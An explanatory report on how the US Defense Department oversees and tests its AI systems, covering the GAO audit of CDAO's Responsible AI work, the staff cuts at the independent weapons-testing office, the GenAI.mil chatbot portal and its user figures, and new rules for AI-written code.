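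The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…* (2024) found that two basic documents were overdue. One was a chartering directive to define CDAO's role, due by June 1, 2022, and the other was an accompanying instruction on AI policy. Both were still drafts in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies. Officials at CDAO and in the chief information officer's organisation said the lack of policy had caused confusion about what CDAO was responsible for.

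The inspector general made two recommendations, and CDAO's representative neither agreed nor disagreed with them. CDAO satisfied the first before the evaluation came out, by producing an implementation plan for the Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy. The second, to issue the directive and the instruction, was still open then. The directive now exists, since GAO cites it as the source of CDAO's authority over AI policy. It is unclear whether the instruction exists, but if it does, Czyz's description suggests that it hasn't turned the tenets into binding rules.

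### CDAO's move in August 2025

On August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg placed CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Until then, its head had reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the change "an effective demotion". The move reversed part of a December 2021 decision, when the Pentagon created CDAO to replace the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The centre had started under the chief information officer, and reporting directly to the deputy secretary was supposed to give CDAO more power.

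Feinberg said he wanted to unify AI strategy, development and implementation, bring research closer to operations, and deliver capabilities faster. He also promised to preserve CDAO's statutory responsibilities. Supporters said the new arrangement would carry AI "from laboratory to battlefield". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought troops would take the move to mean "This isn't a priority", whatever its intent.

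A precedent favours Shanahan. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider doing the same for CDAO, or ask GAO to compare the reporting structures.

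The move's effect on oversight may be more important than its effect on adoption, which is the subject of most of this debate. The under secretary who now supervises CDAO also runs Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which grants waivers. If the Responsible AI Division wants a project to complete a test and the project's leader wants a waiver, the official who decides is also the division's superior and has orders to remove barriers. Under the old arrangement, the division could have taken its case to the deputy secretary, whose office issued the tenets. It might have lost there too, but someone outside the dispute would have heard its case.

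### Unfinished tasks and empty posts

CDAO's own records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan as incomplete, leaving 35, or about 55%, finished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on a small site about federal agencies, reports that the department's management plan for fiscal 2025 set completion targets of 56% by the end of fiscal 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon was therefore still one task short of its September 2024 target. To meet the 2026 target, it would have had to finish another 19 tasks in the remaining five months.

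The percentage of tasks completed is a crude measure because it gives the same weight to appointing a Responsible AI lead as to building a tool for testing models. Bureaucracy Times points out that CDAO tracked whether the tasks were complete but had no metrics for Responsible AI itself. Officials could therefore have finished all 64 tasks without knowing whether any AI system had become more reliable.

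A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for Responsible AI in CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, and by February 2026 CDAO had filled three. This shortage is in the Responsible AI Division, not in CDAO as a whole, which is easy to miss in press coverage such as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office restructured after its move. The shortage also affects the components, since officials said in the audit that they could apply the guidelines more easily if they had more access to people who know them.

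In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had defined AI work roles but hadn't made anyone responsible for entering them in its personnel databases or set a timetable for doing so. Without that information, it can't forecast how many specialists it will need or easily tell whether another office has the skills missing from the Responsible AI Division.

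GAO made three recommendations in that report, and the Pentagon partially agreed with them. The Pentagon later promised to finish coding the work roles by September 2026, if it got more money, and to complete related steps by March 2027. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. The two recommendations on identifying the workforce were still open. The third was to make personnel plans consistent, and GAO considered it partially addressed. The Pentagon had improved its main plan but still used terms such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce" for groups that include AI staff.

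### The council that stopped meeting

The working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials acknowledged this to GAO and blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. The government-wide effort was probably the White House working group that the Pentagon said in a 2024 statement it was co-chairing. That group was adapting the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit to help other agencies meet their own risk-management rules.

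Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four components said they had run into problems during the gap, which collaboration could have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own system for governing AI and found it hard to learn what other components were doing. These harms are fairly modest, mostly delay and duplicated effort, but the council existed to solve this kind of problem.

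The council has met again since August 2025, but no charter or other document sets out its members' roles and responsibilities or how often they must meet. GAO considers the council "at risk of lapsing again". A charter would make it harder for the council to stop meeting unnoticed, but the council would still depend heavily on CDAO having enough staff to prepare meetings and act on members' requests.

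GAO had also raised weak coordination before. In March 2022 it recommended better guidance on collaboration, better AI strategies and a better inventory of AI projects. GAO closed the first of these recommendations after the Pentagon published its AI adoption strategy in November 2023. The inventory still has gaps, so CDAO oversees the responsible use of AI without a complete list of the AI in use. CDAO officials told GAO that the true number of use cases was probably higher than the 378 they had reported.

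### The ten use cases

The survey covered the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, and also the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their ten cases included automatic target recognition, agentic AI, surveillance processing and tactical decision support.

GAO warned that the results can't be generalised to the whole department. Ten cases are less than 3% of the reported total, and one case is little evidence of how a large organisation such as the Army handles the rest. The answers also came from officials involved in building the systems, who know their projects well but are unlikely to be neutral.

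Four of the ten said that the requirements for their system weren't aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Requirements are the formal list of what a system must do, and testers check the finished product against them. If the requirements don't say that users must be able to audit a system, it can pass every test without anyone having tried to audit it. Still, a team can require sensible safeguards without consulting the tenets. Czyz also told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so their requirements may well change.

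Six officials said that their offices had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and four said that theirs had not. The six answers should not count against those offices, because a responsible team should look for risks and it is hard to imagine a military AI system that has none. Some of the other four offices may not have reached the stage of looking for risks, but if any were close to fielding a system, their answer is more worrying.

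Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether there would be any. Monitoring has to catch the problems that testing misses. Someone has to design the logs, pay for the staff and decide which results should raise an alarm, all of which is harder to arrange once a system is in use.

The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. Staff can't enter details of a secret system into a tool on an unclassified network, so a Marine team that wanted to use such tools for a classified project might have had no way to do so. The best-known tool is the Responsible AI Toolkit, a process for tracking how well a project follows the ethical principles. The DoD Inspector General notes that the toolkit is voluntary.

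The Air Force's respondent complained that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Filling the empty posts at CDAO wouldn't solve this, because the missing information belongs to the companies. Contracts could require them to disclose it, but the "any lawful use" clause doesn't.

The audit is good evidence that the Pentagon's oversight is weak in several places, but none of these answers describes a system failing, such as by misidentifying a target or misleading a commander. GAO was reviewing oversight. Testers such as the operational test office, which GAO has reviewed separately, judge whether a targeting system hits the right things. The audit gives no assurance that the systems are safe, either, since three of the ten officials couldn't say whether anyone would be watching for errors.

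### Whether the components can govern themselves

The weakness of the centre would matter less if the components could oversee their own AI, and there is a reasonable argument that they can. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency presumably knows more about how image analysis goes wrong than any policy office. A central team could never have inspected everything. Even with all ten posts filled, each person in the Responsible AI Division would have had about 38 use cases to follow, and with three people, each has 126.

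The survey offers some support for this view. Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its chosen case. Nine of the ten had established or begun to establish oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, according to EconoTimes.

These numbers are weak evidence that oversight is working. A component that has "taken steps" may have produced only a draft, and a body that exists in guidance may never have examined a system. The working council was also a permanent body, and it went more than half a year without meeting. Records of how often the components' boards meet and whether they have ever delayed or changed a project would be more useful.

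Some of the problems in the audit are also too big for one component to solve. When the Air Force tried to build its own governance, it had difficulty getting examples from the other components. Every service that works with secret data would benefit from tools on classified networks, so it makes little sense for each to build its own. A vendor that refuses to explain its model to the Air Force might be more forthcoming with the whole Pentagon. The components are probably the right people to judge individual systems, but they need a central body to share methods, supply tools and bargain with companies.

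### The Pentagon's response

GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency in a charter, and that it address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had implemented neither by October 22, and the Pentagon didn't reply when NPR asked when it would.

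The charter should be easy to produce, since it is a short document that needs a signature. The promise on staffing is hard to reconcile with what CDAO officials told the auditors about the vacancies. The Pentagon could perhaps meet the recommendation without hiring, for example by borrowing specialists from its components, but the components say they are short of this expertise too.

Neither reform fits easily with Hegseth's approach. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he called it unacceptable that the Pentagon runs on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". A council with a charter and a fixed schedule is the kind of committee he was criticising. But if the council had been meeting in early 2025, the Air Force might have had its answers from the other components sooner.

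GAO can't force an agency to act on its recommendations, so it has asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to carry out the earlier ones on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. Those were still open in May 2026.

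## The cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office

While GAO was auditing Responsible AI, the Pentagon's most independent weapons testers were also losing staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), where they work, to cut about three-quarters of its civilian posts. Most of the programmes it oversees are ships, aircraft, missiles and vehicles, so the cuts affect AI less directly than conventional weapons.

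### What operational testing adds

A weapon's maker and the programme office buying it test it first, mainly to see whether it meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, troops then use it on realistic missions against the kinds of threat they would face in combat. A radio could pass every laboratory check and still fail operational testing because soldiers wearing gloves can't work the controls. The aim is to learn whether a weapon will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO).

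The military services run these tests through their own agencies. The operational test office approves the plans, judges the results, and reports them to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Its director answers to neither the service buying the weapon nor the company selling it. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Officials told CNN that the office can't stop a programme. It has influence because Congress reads its reports before deciding what to fund.

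DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows how often systems reach operational testing and then fall short. In the year to September 2025, the office had enough data to judge whether 11 systems were operationally effective, and rated four effective, four partially effective and three not effective. It rated only three of 13 systems fully suitable, a measure that includes reliability, safety and training. Over the previous nine years, about half of all systems had passed on each measure. The numbers are too small to show that weapons are getting worse.

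The office also judges the tests themselves. It considered the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason tests fell short was that the system tested sometimes differed from the one troops would receive.

### The order of May 2025

Hegseth gave his reasons in a two-page memo of May 27, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior executives on leave, and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

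Albon reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) that, according to her sources, the order was at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile shield. The Pentagon denied this and told CNN that the decision had "everything to do with rooting out redundancies". Golden Dome was still on the office's oversight list that September, so the order had not formally ended the office's role, if that was the aim. In August 2026 Warren and Norcross were still asking to see the studies behind the order and the savings estimate.

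The Pentagon had good reason to change how it tests weapons. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policies, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated short rounds, and getting continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, neither the Pentagon nor the services had addressed any of the 13 by August 2026. Most of these changes would give testers more work, which would be hard for a much smaller office to handle.

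### What GAO found

Press accounts of the cut range from "more than 50%" to 74% of staff, partly because they count different things. GAO found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of the original posts were filled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30 as GAO-26-108859, reports that the office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, still 64% below the original 126. A table of posts by area in the same audit adds up to only 89 for May 2025, perhaps because it leaves out a directorate that the office abolished. The drop from 89 to 45 is about half, the figure that Kane and Chaudhry gave.

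The recovery was uneven. The team that assesses cyber defences fell from ten posts to five and was back to nine by January 2026. The land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had regained only one.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Military Times (2026) reported from GAO's briefing slides that some programmes were removed for routine reasons, because they had finished testing, merged or ended, while others were removed because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. In July 2025, the office dropped a chemical weapons detector. It said the design had stabilised, but the programme had not yet finished retesting changes meant to improve detection and reduce false alarms.

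Even with fewer programmes on its list, the office had nearly four for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from about two before the cuts. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one area where expertise was lacking. The officers also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, manages the data under contract. Losing secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee.

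The office's published output also slowed. Its annual report lists 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal 2025, of which the office completed 23 in the eight months through May and five in the remaining four, with none in August or September. The timing of reports depends on test schedules, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the office lost capacity, but it is consistent with what the action officers described.

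GAO was also worried about programmes that never reach the list. The middle tier of acquisition is a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, and Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of it. By February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts. The services can still test the others themselves, but without independent oversight. Action officers feared that the services might choose the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law on the office's duties doesn't mention these programmes, so GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should. The omission matters more now that the Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules not set by statute.

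GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, although its summary gives no figure for time saved. The action officers told GAO that the losses made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would reach troops. They have an interest in saying so, but they also know the work best. This is evidence of weaker oversight but, as Military Times notes, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. A smaller office would also be less likely to discover such a case.

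### The missing public reports

Outsiders then lost easy access to the office's findings. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and the page for its current oversight list now requires a military access card. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying a Bloomberg story, attributes the decision to the office's director, Amy Henninger.

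An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, since AI is good at combining scattered unclassified details. But one statute requires an unclassified annual report, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports publicly. The removal also did little to protect information already in circulation. POGO found that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's website on August 17, accessible to anyone who knew the address, and published its own archive.

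### Which AI systems the office sees

A programme joins the oversight list if it is very expensive, attracts strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provides an important combat capability. The list of September 30, 2025 includes several systems that depend on AI or autonomy, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Others are an extra-large unmanned submarine and the Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, a ground station that helps soldiers find targets in sensor data. The staff cuts directly reduce independent scrutiny of the AI in these programmes.

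The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data and managing targets, isn't on the list by name. GenAI.mil isn't either, but it opened in December 2025, after the date of the list. The office would not normally review workplace chatbots, because they aren't weapons and agencies often buy them as subscriptions. Maven's absence is more surprising because it is so close to decisions about the use of force. The public list may omit classified programmes, and other testers may have examined Maven, so its absence doesn't show that nobody has tested it.

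The office can add ordinary workplace software to its list if the software is considered important enough. The list includes the Defense Enterprise Office Solution, a set of productivity and collaboration tools, and in December 2024 the office reported on how well the version for secret data would survive a cyberattack. It has also complained that many of the Pentagon's IT modernisation projects lack an overall test strategy, and warned that deploying them untested puts operations at risk. A chatbot used by much of the workforce could qualify for the list on the same grounds.

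If the office did test a chatbot, it would have little guidance. Its main rules for testing AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". As issued, it "does not apply" to generative AI, which produces text or images. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The office promised to cover both once test methods had matured.

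The manual sets demanding requirements for the systems it does cover. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see, so that a model can't score well by having learned the test. The set must also contain unfamiliar and faulty inputs, to show how the model performs when conditions change. Testers must also study how people work with the system, including how usable they find it and how often it does something nobody intended.

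Extending these rules to language models would take specialists, but the reorganisation abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which, judging by its name, seems the natural place for this work. In its annual report, the office asks for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and plans to study the gaps left by recent cuts to the testing workforce. An intelligence unit that serves the office is building an AI tool to summarise intelligence documents, among other things. If that tool is generative, as seems likely, the manual has no procedure for testing it.

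Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of the office in May 2025, argued in the annual report for merging much of the testing that contractors, developers and operational testers now do separately. He also wanted to use data from early versions of software already in service. That suits AI in some ways, but an evaluation becomes less independent as the evaluator relies more on a contractor's data.

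### Guidance for testing AI during development

A separate office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering handles developmental testing, which most AI software will go through first. The office has guidebooks instead of a formal AI policy. It issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), in September.

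Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a webinar on the first guidebook, explained that instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks supply the detail. The guidebook covers the quality of training data, the use of synthetic data, how much testers can see of a model's workings, and how its users plan to employ it. The presenters were already inviting people to help with a second version. A guidebook is easier to revise than a formal policy, which is useful when the technology changes this fast, but it is also easier for a programme manager in a hurry to set aside.

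The developmental testers want to rely more on simulation, involve users in the design, and work with contractors in ways that protect the companies' intellectual property, according to the Department of Defense. Protecting it could conflict with the need to see inside a model, as the Air Force found with its vendors.

### How the software acquisition pathway handles AI

Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a route for buying software called the Software Acquisition Pathway, and its leaders later directed programmes built mainly around software to use it. Programmes first write plans, then deliver working software in short cycles. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether the rules give programme offices enough guidance to buy AI this way.

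They invented two programmes and took both through the planning phase on paper. One was a targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, using equipment near the front, where communications are unreliable. The other was conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. The comparison helps separate problems specific to AI from vague guidance that would affect any software. For each programme they looked at five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight. They rated the guidance for the targeting system on each concern as explicit, partial or absent.

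Only testing earned an "explicit" rating. The core rules require a test strategy, and extra CDAO guidance explains how to test a model whose output varies and how to map the conditions in which it performs well. A programme office that doesn't know about that guidance could still write tests suited to ordinary software. The rating also doesn't cover whether the programme has anyone able to carry out the tests.

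The other four concerns were "partial". On data, the rules protect sensitive material and direct programmes to negotiate rights early, but they don't require records of where the training data came from or standards for labelling it, so the government might be unable to retrain the model later. On cybersecurity, no rule clearly requires a record linking each released version to its data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Without one, investigators looking into a bad targeting recommendation might not be able to tell whether a software exploit or poisoned training data caused it.

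The maintenance rules call for monitoring but don't specify how far performance must decline before a model is retrained or approved again, so an office could treat a new model as a routine software update. The Responsible AI documents call for human control, but the pathway has no fixed point at which a programme must show that an operator can override the system before full development begins. The ordinary rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

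Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch of the pathway, with a required annex on data and written triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval. This seems more useful than another set of principles, because the requirements would appear in documents that programme staff already have to write.

The study analysed policy and did not measure any fielded system. The analyst with experience of defence buying assigned all the ratings alone. A real programme might fill the gaps through its contract or its own expertise, or ignore rules that look explicit on paper. Lugo and Davis also caution that their findings may apply less well to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil. They worked from documents collected in November 2025, before Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. At that pace, offices would have to decide far more often whether a changed model needs fresh approval.

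## GenAI.mil: chatbots for the whole defence workforce

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. Hegseth announced it on December 9, 2025, in a memo to all service members, civilian employees and contractors. He told them to make it part of their "daily workflows immediately", as Arroyo reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025). GenAI.mil has brought AI to more Pentagon staff than any other system. The Pentagon has published a lot about how many people use it, but almost nothing about its performance.

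### What staff can do with it

The site is approved for impact level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data, such as health records. The intelligence office therefore couldn't run its summariser there. A CDAO official said in May 2026 that the Pentagon planned to add models at every classification level, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

Google's Gemini was the only model available for almost nine months, until the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government on August 31, 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude before its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, as Vincent explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

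OpenAI had announced its part on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), so its model took more than six months to arrive. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes at least some of that time to security testing. Hegseth wants new models in the field within 30 days of release, but connecting a new vendor probably takes much longer than updating a model that is already there.

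Users can ask questions, upload files, search the web and run longer research tasks, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). When someone asks about uploaded files, the software searches them for relevant passages and gives these to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In June the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the site (CDAO, 2026), so staff can now look up policy in the same place they draft memos.

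Staff can also build agents, versions of the software customised for particular tasks. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By late June, CDAO put the number at "hundreds of thousands". Many are probably little more than saved instructions for a repetitive job. Someone familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. But nobody has published a breakdown, and the Pentagon's inventory of 378 AI use cases can't show what each agent does or who has checked it.

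### What the user figures count

The best-known figures come from Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees CDAO. He said on June 12 that the Pentagon had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users in total by early July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The latest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The February figure is from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

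| Date | Reported figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users | DefenseScoop |
| February 9, 2026 | over 1 million | unique users since launch | Department of War |
| April 23 | over 1.2 million | "discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| May 22 | 1.3 million | users, who had sent over 57 million prompts | CDO Magazine |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | people using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
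| June 23 | over 1.6 million | staff who "have used" the site | CDAO |
| July 2 | almost 1.7 million | users | Kelley |
| August 31 | over 1.7 million | unique users since launch | Department of War |
| September 24 | over 2 million | users in one week | Graham |

Most of these figures are running totals, so someone who logged in once in January and never came back still counts as a "unique user" in August. Michael's "every day" figure was probably a running total too, because it falls between the totals for May and late June.

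The number of prompts also makes daily use unlikely. By late May, 1.3 million users had sent about 57 million prompts, an average of 44 each in more than five months. If the first million users had sent one prompt every working day from February 9, they would have sent over 70 million by then. Some people surely use the site daily, but many must use it rarely.

The September figure is more informative because it covers a fixed period. It is also higher than the total the Pentagon had given three weeks earlier for the previous nine months, so either the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok quickly brought in several hundred thousand people or the two figures count different things.

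The starting figure of 80,000 users is also doubtful. About 700,000 people across the Pentagon used NIPRGPT, an earlier chatbot for unclassified data, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an association for special-operations troops. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the 80,000 as users of commercial AI tools, which might explain the gap. Compared with NIPRGPT's total, the number of users had roughly doubled by June, rather than grown nearly nineteenfold.

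The growth still matters. Over half the Pentagon's workforce used the site in one week in September, even by the larger of its two workforce estimates, 3.5 million. But staff were under orders to use it, and by early February five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Glassman said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything onto it, and Hegseth's strategy ties funding partly to usage.

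The counts also don't show what people used the site for or whether the answers were right. The February announcement cites "proven reliability", but its evidence is that the site had never gone down, which doesn't make the chatbots accurate. Glassman told DefenseScoop that he cared more about efficiency than about the number of users, but didn't expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared this to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. That's reasonable for the value of the whole platform, but it would be easy enough to count the mistakes in a sample of documents.

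### Drafting a report to Congress

The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. Michael described loading "all the papers" for a yearly report onto GenAI.mil and having it write a draft, which he said would take five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time.

He offered this as an example of what staff were discovering they could do, but didn't name a specific report. It is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft. If the papers ran to 400 pages, reading them at two minutes a page would take more than 13 hours, so anyone who finished in five couldn't have compared the whole draft with its sources. An expert who already knew the papers might need much less time, and could concentrate on the figures and main conclusions.

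Glassman's example is a real report, though he didn't name it either. The team writing it was short of people after the Pentagon's deferred resignation programme, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. They may have been right, since text from these models is clearer than many government reports. But the team was judging its own work, and a well-written report can still contain wrong numbers. The staff shortage also left fewer people who could spot an error.

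The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes drafting as a fairly low-risk use, because a human reviewer can catch mistakes before the document goes out. This depends on the reviewer having enough time and knowledge. An invented contract number is easy to look up, but it's much harder to notice that the draft has left out the one paragraph, on page 212 of the source papers, where an engineer warned that a part was failing. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes such omissions even harder to catch.

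When the Pentagon launched the site, it emphasised that Gemini could check its answers against Google Search. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) says this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", but gives no figure. Web search helps with public facts, but it can't confirm how many spare engines are in a warehouse in Guam if that number exists only in an internal spreadsheet.

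An error could be expensive, because Congress uses these reports to decide what to fund and which programmes to question. If a draft repeats an old delivery date, a committee might pay for a second batch of missiles before learning that the first is late. Someone may correct the mistake in a hearing, but committee staff usually know less about the programme than the people who wrote the report. In the remarks DefenseScoop quoted, neither official said who had checked the drafts or whether Congress knew that AI had written them.

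The savings are worth having but small for an organisation this size. Even if all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, cutting that to five would free about 135 full-time staff in a workforce of over three million. The Pentagon has disclosed no error rates, accuracy measures or internal assessment of quality, according to The Next Web. It could use a little of the saved time to check how accurate the drafts are. An office could give 30 finished reports to people who hadn't worked on them and have those people trace every number back to its source.

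### Training and the rules for software

The Pentagon offered free training from the first day. Michael said that by June, 50,000 people had signed up and there was a waiting list. That is about one in 30 of the users he claimed. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that a year after the launch, the Pentagon was still creating "very basic" mandatory AI training for staff.

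When asked about false answers, Michael said there was "risk in everything" and that the site had guardrails and clear written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which staff could also misuse. That comparison fits forbidden uses, such as searching for something the Pentagon doesn't want its staff to look up, but it doesn't address the risk that someone who follows every rule will get a false answer.

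The most detailed new rules cover software and are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). It is a formal instruction, so it binds the military services and agencies in a way that the Responsible AI tenets don't. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed it on August 31, the day ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, and it took effect on September 8.

Under the instruction, code written by AI is "unverified input" that must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code written by people. A person must approve any change to functions critical to security or safety, and developers remain accountable for the result. They may put non-public code or documents only into approved chatbots that run on the Pentagon's own systems. For proprietary software, the vendor must guarantee by contract that it won't share the government's data or use that data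 to train outside models. Teams must also record the models and versions they used, which would help investigators trace a fault that appears in several programs.

These are sensible rules, and some developers were already strict. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that Navy teams at Dahlgren, Virginia, who use an OpenAI model hosted on their own network, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it goes into use. Developers also turn down code that works but is clumsy or unnecessary, so the figure isn't an error rate, but it does show that they read the code.

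No equivalent rule seems to have been published for reports, briefings or policy advice. Tests can show whether code runs correctly, but checking a report requires going back to its sources. There is a good case for treating an AI-written report to Congress as unverified input too.

One paragraph of the instruction requires the services and agencies to set measurable performance benchmarks for every "AI-enabled capability", confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and continue monitoring it in use. Because the paragraph is in a section about software development, officials may apply it only to software teams. Read literally, it could also cover the agents that staff build, and perhaps GenAI.mil itself. The section doesn't set the benchmarks or require anyone to publish the results, and organisations can apply for exceptions.

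### The pilot for classifying information

On October 5, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a trial of AI in classification, the process of deciding which information is secret and how secret it is. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the trial, which will use the Air Force's own Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) and should start on a small scale within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

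The existing classification process works badly. Hundreds of officials can make an original classification decision, which is the first decision that something needs protection. An Air Force notice to industry in August described old software, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Unnecessary secrecy also does harm, for example by keeping a warning from an allied unit that could have used it.

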